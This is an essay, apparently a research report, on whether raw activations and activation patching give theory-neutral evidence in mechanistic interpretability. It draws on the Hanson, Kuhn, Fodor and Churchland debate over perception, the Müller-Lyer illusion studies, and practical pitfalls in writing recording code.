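# Whether raw activations and causal interventions are theory-neutral evidence in neural network interpretability

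## What interpretability researchers measure and what neutral observation would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Because the network is a mathematical function run on a computer, researchers can record any intermediate number it computes, change that number, and see how this affects the output. Establishing what these numbers mean is much harder, and researchers who study the same network with the same software often disagree about it.

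Philosophers of science have argued over a general version of this problem since the 1950s. If scientists' existing theories shape what they observe, observation is a poor way to choose between theories. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Jerry Fodor (1984) defended theory-neutral observation by arguing that perception is largely independent of the perceiver's beliefs. Paul Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, rejected both this account of perception and Fodor's conclusion. For neural networks, the question is whether the recorded numbers are observations that stay the same when theories of the network change.

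### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces them to non-specialists with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, "Colosseum" takes four tokens. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table it learned in training. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as this vector and which each layer reads from and adds to. In Gaperon, the Llama-type model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 layers.

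Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and it consists of several units, the attention heads, that work side by side. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of that other position's value the head adds to the stream at the querying position. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. At the final token, "in", the heads can thus bring over material from the "Colosseum" tokens. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the step in one line:

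Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z))

Here Z is the residual stream before the step, Norm rescales it, and Attn is the joint output of the heads. Next, a two-layer feed-forward network processes each position independently (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023) and also adds its result to the stream.

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream's final value is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every head and feed-forward layer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this lets researchers examine a single head's contribution without interpreting the whole model at once.

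After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Only the prediction at the last position is based on the whole prompt, and its most probable token is "Rome".

### Recording, scoring and changing the numbers

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes at an intermediate step for a given input. To record one, a researcher has to specify where in the computation to look. TransformerLens, an open-source library that loads more than 9,000 language models, provides named locations for this purpose, called hook points. Its documentation page *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a step that passes its input on unchanged and to which the user can attach a function. The function can copy the vector,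 edit it, or replace it. For instance, "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" refers to the residual stream as it leaves block 5 (a block is a layer). Recording at that hook point on a ten-token prompt, in a model as wide as Gaperon, produces a table of ten rows and 4,096 columns.

In this report, a reading is any number that researchers get from a network by a fixed procedure, before anyone interprets it. Activations are the simplest readings, and researchers derive several other kinds from them.

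An attribution score measures how much an input or component contributed to an output under a stated method. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, that many of these methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average or another stand-in value, then measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then read off how much of each direction a given activation contains.

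Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. It takes three passes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and notes the answer, "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, swapping in the stored Eiffel Tower vector from layer 20 at the token "Tower", and the model predicts "Paris".

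They also read that vector with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer to find which vocabulary tokens the stream is closest to. For the layer-20 vector at "Tower", "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

### A fixed lower level and a theory-laden upper one

One could report that the top prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris" when the layer-20 vector was inserted, or that the vector encodes the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris. Someone could accept the first report and doubt the second without disputing any of the measurements. Perhaps the vector encodes only that the subject is a French landmark, and later layers supply the city. That would fit the logit lens ranking, which places "France" ahead of "Paris". Further experiments might settle the disagreement.

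The proposal generalises from cases like this. According to it, readings form a fixed lower level that is the same for everyone, whatever theory of the network they hold. Theory enters at an upper level, where researchers label features and describe circuits, neither of which a hook returns. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a fundamental unit of a network's representations that does not break down into simpler independent factors. A circuit is a subnetwork of components that together produce some behaviour.

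Even the vocabulary of the upper level is unsettled. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a thing inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes for the property of the input that it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Such disagreements are tolerable if the lower level is fixed, because researchers can return to shared evidence. Otherwise, rival camps may be collecting evidence with methods that already favour their own views.

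### Hanson and Kuhn on observation

The two-level picture is older than neural networks, and Hanson (1965), one of its best-known critics, attacked it in *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958. He describes a "formula" that philosophers use when scientists disagree about what they see, which is that the scientists start from the same visual data and interpret them differently. Hanson thought this too simple. He imagined two astronomers watching the dawn together, Tycho Brahe, who held that the earth stands still, and Johannes Kepler, who held that the sun does. The same light reaches both, their retinal images match, and their sketches of the scene could be identical. Yet Tycho sees the sun setting out on its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a stationary star. Hanson argued that the interpretation is part of the seeing, rather than something each man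 adds to a neutral pattern afterward. He called observation "theory-laden" because prior knowledge of a thing shapes how it is observed.

Another of his examples is closer to interpretability. Two microbiologists look at the same slide. One sees a Golgi body, an organ of the cell, and the other sees a clot left behind by poor staining. They disagree about whether the staining technique revealed the object or created it.

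Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts two of his cases. In an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, people who briefly saw an anomalous playing card, such as a black four of hearts, reported a normal one. Kuhn concluded that things look different to people with different concepts. In the other case, an Aristotelian physicist studying a pendulum would have measured the weight of the stone, how high it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest, whereas Galileo attended to the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

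Hanson's argument about seeing applies only in part to stored activations. He insisted that people see and that cameras are blind, and a hook that copies a vector to memory is like a camera in this respect. One can accept his account of Tycho and Kepler and still hold that two researchers with opposed theories will find the same numbers in the file. Hanson would deny, however, that a file of numbers is by itself an observation.

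Kuhn's pendulum example raises a harder problem, because it concerns which quantities researchers record at all. Nobody can recover swing times that an Aristotelian didn't write down, but interpretability researchers with a new theory can partly remedy such gaps by running the old prompt again and recording what earlier researchers left out, provided the model is still available.

Theory-ladenness also has a broader form that does not depend on human perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a thermometer. Anyone who uses its reading as evidence of a patient's temperature relies on claims about how such thermometers behave, even if they have never thought about those claims. If the claims are false, the reading is not good evidence. In that sense, every use of observational evidence is theory-laden, whether the record comes from a person or a machine.

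### Three senses of neutrality

Much of the disagreement about neutral observation comes from using one word for three properties.

An observation is *presupposition-free* if its truth depends on no general empirical assumption. Churchland insists on this sense and presents it as the traditional one. It is so demanding that even the thermometer reading, taken as a report of the patient's temperature, doesn't meet it.

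An observation is *observer-invariant* if observers with different theories obtain the same observation. Fodor (1988) puts this property at the centre of the debate in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, where he asks under what psychological conditions people with different theories can still reach a perceptual consensus.

An observation is *dispute-neutral* if it assumes nothing that the rival theories disagree about. Fodor relies on this sense as well. He concedes that perception has built-in assumptions, about geometry for example, but argues that it is still neutral in almost all the disputes that scientists want observation to resolve. Whether an observation is dispute-neutral therefore depends on which dispute it is used in.

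An example from eighteenth-century chemistry shows how the three senses of neutrality differ. Joseph Priestley had a test for what he took to be a gas's content of phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released. He ran a sample into a tube of water, added nitric oxide, and noted how far the water level changed. He taught the method to Antoine Lavoisier, who later abandoned phlogiston and decided that the change indicated oxygen. Lavoisier still reported the same water levels as Priestley. The levels were observer-invariant, and they were dispute-neutral between the two chemists. They were not presupposition-free as a measure of anything about the gas, because both men had to assume, among other things, that the tube did not leak.

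A result can also be observer-invariant without being dispute-neutral. This is the combination to watch for in interpretability, because software makes observer-invariance easy to achieve. Everyone who runs the same trained sparse autoencoder on the same activations will get the same output. But the method assumes that the network represents things as sparse sums of directions, so if researchers disagree about that assumption, their agreement on the output cannot count as neutral evidence for it.

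Churchland makes a similar charge against Fodor. He writes that if everyone shares the same hard-wired assumptions, the result is "a universal dogmatism", not neutrality. Fodor answers that nobody claimed perception was free of assumptions. Each is right about neutrality in his own sense of the term. In *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita find another ambiguity in the exchange, which is sometimes about perceptual experience and sometimes about the judgments people make from it.

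### Two claims in one paper

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state that measurements in their field, as in other sciences, "are not neutral". One reason they give is that patching results can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which metric is used to score the output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, appear at first to hold both positions. Early in the paper, they contrast interpretability with sciences limited by their instruments, writing that "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible". They argue that this is because a neural network is a deterministic function, and researchers know its weights and architecture and can intervene anywhere in it. Later, they write that "all observations (and interpretations)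 are theory-laden", citing Kuhn, Pierre Duhem and Karl Popper.

The two statements are compatible if they concern different senses of neutrality. Reproducibility means that readings are observer-invariant. The same weights, prompt and hook point give the same vector no matter who runs the model, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Theory-ladenness, in the broad sense of the thermometer example, means that observations rest on assumptions, which can be true even of observer-invariant readings. Neither statement addresses whether readings are dispute-neutral. That question probably has no general answer, because it depends on which theories are in conflict and which reading is used to decide between them.

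Ayonrinde and Jaburi's support for the claim about theory-ladenness is also narrower than the claim. Their worked example is the sparse autoencoder, and using one commits a researcher to a view of how networks represent things. They add that theory enters at every stage of the work, from formulating the problem to semantic interpretation. The example is a good reason not to treat learned features as theory-free, but it is much weaker evidence that raw activations are theory-laden, because it concerns what researchers do to activations after recording them.

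The thermometer argument is the relevant one for raw activations, and its strength depends on what someone uses the activations to claim. A researcher who reports that a hook point returned a certain vector on a certain prompt assumes little beyond working software, but one who says the vector encodes the location of the Eiffel Tower assumes a good deal about how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this difference in a footnote, taking a position very close to one Hanson rejected: researchers may agree on the data and the statistical tests but still disagree on the interpretation because their underlying theories differ.

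## Fodor and Churchland on whether perception is neutral between theories

Hanson also complained that saying scientists interpret the same data differently does not explain why they disagree. Fodor quotes the complaint in his 1984 paper and replies that disagreement needs no special explanation, because any body of data fits many theories. He thinks the puzzle is why scientists agree as often as they do, and his answer is that people who hold different theories still see much the same world.

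Fodor makes part of the case through "Granny", an invented old lady who insists on a firm line between observing and inferring. Persuading people by inference requires premises they already accept, so the more two people disagree about, the harder it is for either to persuade the other. Observation can help them agree if what they see does not depend on what they already believe.

### Fodor's argument from a stubborn illusion

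Many psychologists thought that beliefs influence perception. The "New Look" school, which included Jerome Bruner, who worked on the playing-card experiment, treated perception as problem solving. Many different arrangements of objects could produce the same light at the retina, yet people normally see just one. Fodor compares this to Sherlock Holmes working from a few brown hairs and a cigar band. Any number of people could have left them, and Holmes finds the culprit only by adding other things he knows, such as that one suspect is blond. If vision works the same way, prior beliefs help determine what a person sees.

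Fodor accepts that perception resembles Holmes's reasoning but denies that this makes observation depend on theory. His argument runs as follows:

1. Perception is inferential. A stimulus leaves open what caused it, and perceptual processes settle on one cause with the help of background information.
2. This would make observation depend on the perceiver's theories only if those processes could use all of the perceiver's beliefs, or arbitrarily many of them.
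3. They cannot. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still see one as longer.
4. Perception is therefore inferential but encapsulated: it uses some background information and has no access to most of what the perceiver believes.
5. Scientists with rival theories can thus see the same thing, provided that perception has no access to the theories they disagree about.

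The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length. One has an arrowhead at each end, with fins that fold back along the line. The other has fins that splay outward, and it looks longer. Fodor relies on the textbook explanation that people unconsciously see the figures as corners in three dimensions. Splayed fins resemble the far corner of a room, and folded fins resemble the near edge of a building. Both lines take up the same length on the retina, so if one is farther away, it must be longer. On this account, vision uses background information about corners and distance, but not the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal, or even that they are flat marks on paper.

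Fodor writes that all the standard illusions he knows of behave like this. But an illusion shows only that certain beliefs don't affect a certain perceptual process, and concluding that scientific theories don't affect it either requires a further inference. Fodor acknowledges this and treats encapsulation as an empirical hypothesis. He argues mainly that *if* it is true, the psychological case against neutral observation fails.

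Fodor uses "module" for a process that draws inferences from a restricted store of information. His example is the process that recognizes sentences in speech, which would use only the sound of the utterance and a grammar of the language. A listener whose hearing drew on everything they knew would tend to hear what they expected, and would struggle to make out an unexpected sentence, such as a line about Piglet nudging Pooh in a philosophy lecture. Since expectations are sometimes wrong, Fodor thinks an organism may be safer if its perception ignores most of them.

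The restriction also limits which properties people can observe. Fodor bets that "red" will turn out to name an observable property and "proton" will not, because vision cannot use knowledge of physics. He sets aside the looser sense in which scientists call instrument readings observations.

### How things look and what people believe

The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who knows about the illusion and believes they are equal. Fodor uses "observation" only for how things look, and claims neutrality only for that. In his model, modules supply hypotheses about the world, and the person weighs these against everything else they know before forming a belief, so their theories can affect what they believe even if they don't affect how things look.

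He also does not claim that observation is infallible. People can be wrong even about how things look to them. If the textbook explanation is right, viewers of the illusion see corners without noticing that they do, and psychologists had to discover this through theory and experiment.

Fodor uses the neutrality of perception to explain scientific consensus. If how things look to people does not depend on their theories, scientists can see that a prediction of a theory they favour has failed. Rivals can also agree on which experiment would decide between them and on how to describe its outcome. Fodor grants that scientists also fudge, bully and deceive themselves, but he thinks they still get unwelcome results and often recognize them as such. This explanation has a gap, because any statement describing an outcome goes beyond how things look. Much of Churchland's criticism concerns that gap.

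The illusion also leaves open whether perception can change over longer periods. It shows that a belief does not alter perception at the moment of looking, or in Fodor's terms, does not penetrate it *synchronically*. Penetration is *diachronic* if training or experience gradually changes the information that perception can use. Fodor accepts that this sometimes happens, since children who grow up in China hear Chinese as a language and others do not. But he sees no reason to think that just any learning can have such effects. For example, perhaps no amount of education in astronomy would stop the sun from appearing to move.

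### Shared assumptions and trained senses

Churchland grants encapsulation for the sake of argument and still charges Fodor with "universal dogmatism". He also points out that perceivers would agree only until a mutant or an alien arrived with different assumptions built in.

Fodor replies in 1988 that the shared assumptions cover a narrow subject that scientists seldom dispute, roughly how three-dimensional objects project onto the retina. He adds that people may be able to discover and correct their own perceptual biases by testing theories of perception against observations that those biases do not affect. He counts the aliens among worries that are "Merely Baroque".

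This reply establishes only dispute-neutrality, but Fodor sometimes claims more. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, point out that in the same passage Fodor claims enough neutrality for what Churchland calls a "theory-neutral foundation for knowledge". A foundation in Churchland's sense cannot contain any questionable assumptions.

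Churchland also denies that perception is encapsulated. People can choose which way they see an ambiguous drawing, such as the figure that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. In a more surprising case, a folded card stands upright with one half in slight shadow. If a viewer closes one eye and imagines the fold pointing the other way, the shadow will look like a difference in colour.

Fodor answers that viewers flip such figures by moving their gaze, and that believing the drawing is a duck does not help. He compares this to people speeding up their hearts by touching their toes a hundred times, which does not show that beliefs control the heartbeat. Viewers of the card can choose how to see its shape, but not whether the colour changes with it.

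Inverting lenses are a harder case for Fodor. They turn the visual world upside down, and people who first put them on are badly disoriented, even if they know exactly how the lenses work. After about a week of walking around and handling things, they adjust, and the world is said to stop looking inverted. When they take the lenses off, they are briefly disoriented again. Churchland concludes that perception is highly plastic, since a week or two can change something so basic. He adds that none of the people he is defending said a new belief changes perception at once, and that Kuhn, for example, wrote about long apprenticeships.

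Fodor replies that bodies grow, so people must keep recalibrating how they reach for what they see. Adapting to the lenses is an extreme case of that. He cites evidence that subjects hardly adapt if experimenters wheel them around, so that they get no feedback from their own movements. So he would expect plasticity here, but Churchland needs an example in which, say, learning physics reshapes the visual field. Fodor also points out that the New Look psychologists did claim rapid effects, for example that what people expect to see on a playing card affects what they see.

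Fodor's position on observer-invariance is weaker than his tone suggests. He admits that nobody knows how far long training can change perception. His standard is that perception must be "encapsulated enough" for observers to agree on what they see despite the actual differences in their training. Some effects of training would be harmless by this standard. For example, if practice sharpens one scientist's eyesight, two scientists can still agree about where a dial points.

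Churchland's other main example is music. With enough practice, people can recognize middle C by ear, or pick out the chords in a piece. He thinks they could learn to hear frequencies in the same way, and that a pedestrian with this skill could tell a passing car's speed without looking. Suppose the car's hum drops from 262 to 220 cycles per second as it passes. Its true frequency is about halfway between, at 241, so the car's motion has shifted the sound by 21 cycles, or about 9 percent. The car must then be travelling at about 9 percent of the speed of sound, roughly 65 miles per hour.

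Fodor objects that a listener trained in musical theory may only have learned new labels for the same sounds. To make his case, Churchland would have to show that training alters the hearing itself, that the change comes from the theory rather than from hours of listening, and that a course in acoustics would alter hearing differently. Neither of them cites an experiment on musicians. Churchland does cite the nerve fibres that run from higher brain areas back toward the senses, but Fodor answers that nobody knows what those fibres do.

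### From sensations to judgments

Churchland's remaining objections would stand even if perception were perfectly encapsulated and everyone had the same sensations in the same circumstances. A sensation is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict a theory. Only a judgment can, and people can learn to respond to the same sensation with judgments that use very different concepts. Identical sensations would therefore give rival theorists no shared evidence.

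Fodor rejects the choice between raw sensations and theory-laden judgments. He holds that modules already produce judgments, but only about how things appear, such as that one line looks longer than another. Other beliefs can correct these judgments later. This answers the objection only if people share concepts for appearances that their theories don't change. Fodor believes they do, which is why he cares whether "red" and "proton" differ.

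To show how deeply theory can enter into such judgments, Churchland imagines a community that grows up with an eighteenth-century theory of heat, in which a fluid called caloric flows from hot things to cold ones. When its members touch a kettle, they immediately judge that it has a high caloric pressure, rather than that it is hot, and they regard this as something they have observed.

Jerry Caloric, a philosopher in the community, argues from a familiar illusion. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The illusion persists even when you know its cause, so Jerry Caloric concludes that judgments of caloric pressure are theory-neutral. Churchland says something must be wrong with this argument, since caloric does not exist, and Fodor's argument has the same form.

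Fodor replies that neutrality was always a claim about experience. If the community gave up caloric for the modern theory of molecular motion, the lukewarm water would feel the same, and only the description would change. He argues that the story shows that *some* descriptions of experience vary with theory, but Churchland needs to show that they all do, including "the dial is pointing to the 7" and "the fluid has turned pink".

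If a believer in caloric and a believer in molecular motion did the experiment together, they could not use "the water has a high caloric pressure for this hand" to settle their dispute, because it assumes one side's answer. They could both accept "the water feels warmer to this hand than to that one". Churchland could fairly say that even this sentence relies on assumptions, such as that the two feelings are comparable. But both theorists share those assumptions, so the description is still neutral in their dispute. The example does not rule out such descriptions, though Fodor does not prove that every scientific dispute has one.

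Churchland has a more general argument that no description can be neutral, and it concerns meaning:

1. To make a judgment is to apply a concept to something.
2. A concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of beliefs.
3. Any such network is a theory.
4. Every judgment, including every observation judgment, therefore presupposes a theory.

To support the claim about meaning, he imagines a term "F" that appears in none of a person's general beliefs. He calls such a term "a wheel that turns nothing", because saying that something is F would imply nothing and rule nothing out.

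Fodor denies that this follows. Even if terms always come with theories attached, the theories need not determine what the terms mean. The sentence "*a* is F" is true if *a* is F and false otherwise, which is enough to make it meaningful whatever else the speaker believes. In the 1984 paper he suggests that "white" gets its meaning from its connection to white things, and that a word can have such a connection independently of other words. He also notes that if meaning depended on the whole network, two people who disagreed about anything would mean different things by all their words, and it would be hard to see how they could disagree about the same claim.

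Churchland anticipates this objection and argues that a weaker claim is enough. If theory contributes even *part* of the meaning of every observation term, then no observation is free of theory. He is right if "neutral" means free of presuppositions. If it means neutral between the sides of a dispute, he would also have to show that the rival theorists differ in the beliefs that fix the meaning of their observation terms. Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about phlogiston, but there is little reason to think they disagreed about anything that fixes the meaning of "the water rose in the tube".

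Ishida and Tsugita conclude that Churchland's case about judgments, as he presents it, depends on whether his theory of meaning is correct, which they leave undecided. They think people's theories probably influence their perceptual judgments but probably not their perceptual experience. That would support Fodor's psychology of perception, but the step from how things appear to a statement about them would remain as open to the influence of theory as before.

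### Who sees the Müller-Lyer illusion

Churchland suggested that people who grew up in a very different visual environment might not see the illusion. Neither he nor Fodor mentioned the large cross-cultural study of this question that Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits had published in 1966. McCauley and Henrich brought it into the debate forty years after it was published.

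Ethnographers in 17 societies showed people pairs of Müller-Lyer lines, varying the lengths from pair to pair, and asked which line was longer. From the answers, the researchers estimated what percentage longer the line with folded fins had to be before a group judged the two equal. A larger percentage means a stronger illusion.

Adults in Evanston, Illinois, needed the line to be about 19 percent longer. Adult San foragers in the Kalahari Desert needed only 1 percent. Among children, the figures ranged from over 20 percent in Evanston to 0 percent among the Suku of the Congo. Children's scores correlated strongly with those of adults in the same society (0.81), so most of the difference between societies was present by the age of eleven. Fodor had written that children are less susceptible than adults because they have seen fewer corners, but children were less susceptible in only three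 of the twelve societies with data on both.

Segall and colleagues suspected that buildings and furniture with straight edges and right angles train people to see the illusion. McCauley and Henrich do not commit to this explanation, but they conclude that experience during the first twenty years of life shapes how people see the figure. Such an effect would be diachronic penetration of the process Fodor used to illustrate encapsulation.

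McCauley and Henrich caution that the data do not show that beliefs affect vision at the moment of looking, or that adults can retrain their vision. They compare the findings to the case of Japanese speakers who grow up unable to hear the difference between the English sounds "r" and "l". If vision is similar, people do not all share the single perceptual world that Fodor hoped for, and perception is less plastic throughout life than Churchland hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) adds that defenders of modules can accommodate the findings by supposing that early experience fixes certain settings in vision, much as it fixes which language a child speaks.

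The San and the residents of Evanston differed in upbringing, and the study did not test whether a scientific theory changes what its supporters see. It counts against observer-invariance across all humans, but Fodor's explanation of scientific consensus could still hold if the theories held by opposing sides in a scientific dispute do not make them see differently.

More recent work questions whether culture produces the illusion at all. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, assemble five kinds of evidence that it does not:

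- **Other animals.** Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. Shown the Müller-Lyer figure, the fish preferred the line that looks longer to people. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys are also susceptible.
- **Natural scenes.** Catherine Howe and Dale Purves took laser distance measurements of landscapes with hills and vegetation. Shapes in the images that matched the longer-looking figure tended to come from physically longer things. The pattern was no stronger in scenes with buildings.
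- **Figures without corners.** The illusion persists if semicircles replace the fins, and even in an arrangement of nine dots.
- **Touch.** Blindfolded people who traced raised versions of the figure judged the central ridges equal when one was 30 percent longer. The corresponding figure for vision was 28 percent.
- **New sight.** Nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Soon after surgery on one eye, all nine gave the answer that fits the illusion on every version of the figure.

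The study of newly sighted children is small, and Joseph Henrich and colleagues have criticized it for using a crude measure and for leaving uncertain how much the children could see beforehand. Amir and Firestone respond that if nine children guessed at random, all nine would choose in line with the illusion only once in 512 times. They add that some people who have been blind since birth, and cannot even sense light, are susceptible to the touch version of the illusion.

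Amir and Firestone also find problems in the 1966 data. Segall and colleagues excluded many participants whose answers looked confused or biased, including more than half of some groups. Including everyone would have moved the Zulu score closer to the Western ones. Several ethnographers who worked through interpreters were unsure what participants had understood. The theory about buildings fits poorly too, since all but two of the non-Western groups lived mainly in rectangular houses. W. H. R. Rivers had reported in 1905 that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the jungle in India, were more susceptible to the illusion than any other group he tested, including the English.

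Together, these findings are strong evidence against the claim that modern surroundings create the illusion, but weaker evidence that experience has no effect on its strength. The results from guppies and newly sighted children show that the illusion can arise without the usual visual upbringing, but not that it is equally strong in everyone. The case that experience doesn't affect its strength rests mainly on faults in the old data, and Amir and Firestone acknowledge that they cannot explain every pattern in those data.

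Their evidence weakens Churchland's argument more than Fodor's. Both philosophers had used the explanation in terms of corners, which is hard to reconcile with versions of the illusion made of dots or raised ridges. Churchland used that explanation to argue that the illusion is a product of training, and his argument has little support without it. Fodor's argument requires only that the illusion persists when people know it is an illusion, which nobody in this debate disputes.

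### Beliefs at the moment of looking

Since the original exchange, psychologists have published hundreds of experiments in which beliefs, desires or emotions seem to change what people see at that moment. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this work in 2016, in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, and argued that none of it is compelling. In one of the experiments, people who held a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap to be narrower than other people did. Firestone and Scholl repeated it but asked participants to adjust a second gap to match the first. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps equally and the effect should have cancelled out. The effect remained, which suggests that the rod changed people's answers but not how the gap looked to them. Fodor drew the same distinction between how things look and what people judge.

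Hearing provides better evidence against Fodor. If a cough replaces one sound in a recorded sentence, listeners often hear the missing sound anyway. Fodor could say that speech recognition fills the gap from its own store of words. But as *Modularity of Mind* explains, the effect also occurs when several words would fit. Listeners who hear "eel" with its first sound missing will hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle, and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Both are English words, so a list of words isn't enough to determine which one they hear, and some knowledge of axles and oranges seems to be involved.

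Leaks of this kind are compatible with Fodor's standard of "encapsulated enough", since rival scientists agree about axles. They also occur where the stimulus is incomplete, and Fodor argued that ambiguity matters little to science because most stimuli are not ambiguous. That may be true of dials, but it is less true of a faint or badly stained specimen under a microscope, like the one Hanson's two microbiologists disagreed about. Scientists often need observation most in cases like that.

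## Applying the modularity argument to recorded activations

People looking at a faint specimen may fill in missing parts with what they expect to see. A hook only copies the activation, so Fodor's argument might work better for recorded activations than for human vision.

### The argument for activations

In 1984 Fodor starts from a rough definition of neutrality. Two organisms with the same perceptual psychology, receiving the same stimulation, will generally observe the same things, however much their theories differ. An argument about activations can follow this pattern:

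1. A recorded activation depends only on the network's weights, the input, the code that runs the network and records from it, and the machine that executes the code.
2. A researcher's theory of the network cannot influence any of these while the program is running.
3. Two researchers with rival theories will therefore record the same numbers if they use the same weights, input, code and machine.
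4. So recorded activations are observer-invariant.

The second step is more secure than the corresponding step in the argument about vision. Fodor inferred that most of what people believe does not affect what they see, because illusions persist even when people know about them, and experiments on hearing count against this conclusion. With a hook, anyone can read the code and check that the researcher's beliefs do not affect the recording. A researcher may be certain that layer 20 stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, but this does not change the recorded vector.

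Arthur Worthington's study of splashing drops illustrates the advantage of automatic recording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worthington began in 1875 by watching drops hit a hard surface under a flash of light and drawing what he had seen. His drawings showed symmetrical splashes, but when he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that the splashes were irregular.

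A hook also does less than Fodor's modules, which produce judgments. It only records activations, so its output is closer to a sensation, and Churchland's objection about sensations applies to it. A vector cannot contradict a theory until someone uses it to make a statement. Rival theorists can both accept the bare report of what the hook returned, much as they can both accept Fodor's "the dial is pointing to the 7".

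### Telescopes, clocks and hooks

Fodor did not extend his argument to instruments. He grants that scientists speak of observing planets through telescopes and reaction times with clocks, but what counts as observation in this sense depends on what the experiment takes for granted. Psychologists can treat a clock's readings as observed reaction times only while nobody doubts the clock. Because this kind of observation presupposes a theory of the instrument, Fodor sets it aside. The neutrality he defends rests on fixed features of human perception. By his standard, a researcher who prints an activation observes only digits on a screen and infers everything else, including the activation's value.

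Observer-invariance establishes neutrality in a dispute only if the rival theories of the network do not disagree about anything the recording instrument relies on. Otherwise, the researchers' agreement on the numbers could depend on an assumption that one side ought to reject.

Instruments can reasonably take over from the senses. Paul Feyerabend, a leading critic of neutral observation, suggested in a thought experiment that scientists could test a theory against a quantity registered by equipment just as well as against human perceptions. But instruments differ in how much theory they need. To produce a functional MRI image of the brain, researchers rely on theories of how protons emit radio signals, how those signals vary with oxygen in the blood, and how oxygen relates to the firing of neurons. The last is a theory about the brain, and neuroscientists could disagree about it.

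A hook needs no such chain, because it copies the number that the network's next step uses. Its user still assumes that the software placed it correctly, that the weights and prompt are the intended ones, and that the arithmetic works. Theories about what a network represents rarely include claims about these matters.

Two failures from 2026 support this. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, recorded activations from Google's Gemma-3-4B in FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold values above 65,504. The activations exceeded the limit, and the failure was obvious because 80 percent of the stored arrays contained only the code for "not a number".

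The other failure was harder to notice. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared one model's outputs on different GPUs. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 includes the date, so runs on different days received different prompts. As a result, outputs that would otherwise have matched across GPUs differed on up to 37.6 percent of prompts, which looked like a hardware effect.

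In both cases the fix required knowledge of number formats or prompt templates but no view about how Gemma or Llama represents the world, so researchers with rival views could have agreed on it. The extra premise is therefore plausible for most disputes about representation.

### Theory in the design of recording code

People inherit most of their perceptual machinery and can change it only slowly, if at all, whereas interpretability researchers write their own recording code and can rewrite it whenever they like. In Fodor's terms, theory cannot penetrate the code synchronically, while it runs, but nothing prevents theory from penetrating it diachronically, through rewrites. Churchland struggled to show that learning physics could reshape what people see, but it is obvious that a new theory of transformers can lead someone to write a different recording hook.

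Every recording involves such choices. Khatri recorded the residual stream after the third block and at 50, 75 and 100 percent of each model's depth, at the last token of the prompt and at the fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens. He left-padded each input to 128 tokens and left out the usual chat template. A researcher also has to decide whether to keep the axes that the model's code happens to use for the vector.

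The purpose of a hook sometimes determines what it discards. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let customers check that a company ran the model they paid for. The company stores some activations as it generates a response, and a checker later recomputes them. Because rounding disturbs small values more than large ones, the hook keeps only the 128 largest values in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. This is sensible for detecting cheating, but it would be useless to a researcher who thought that a network kept important information in its small activations.

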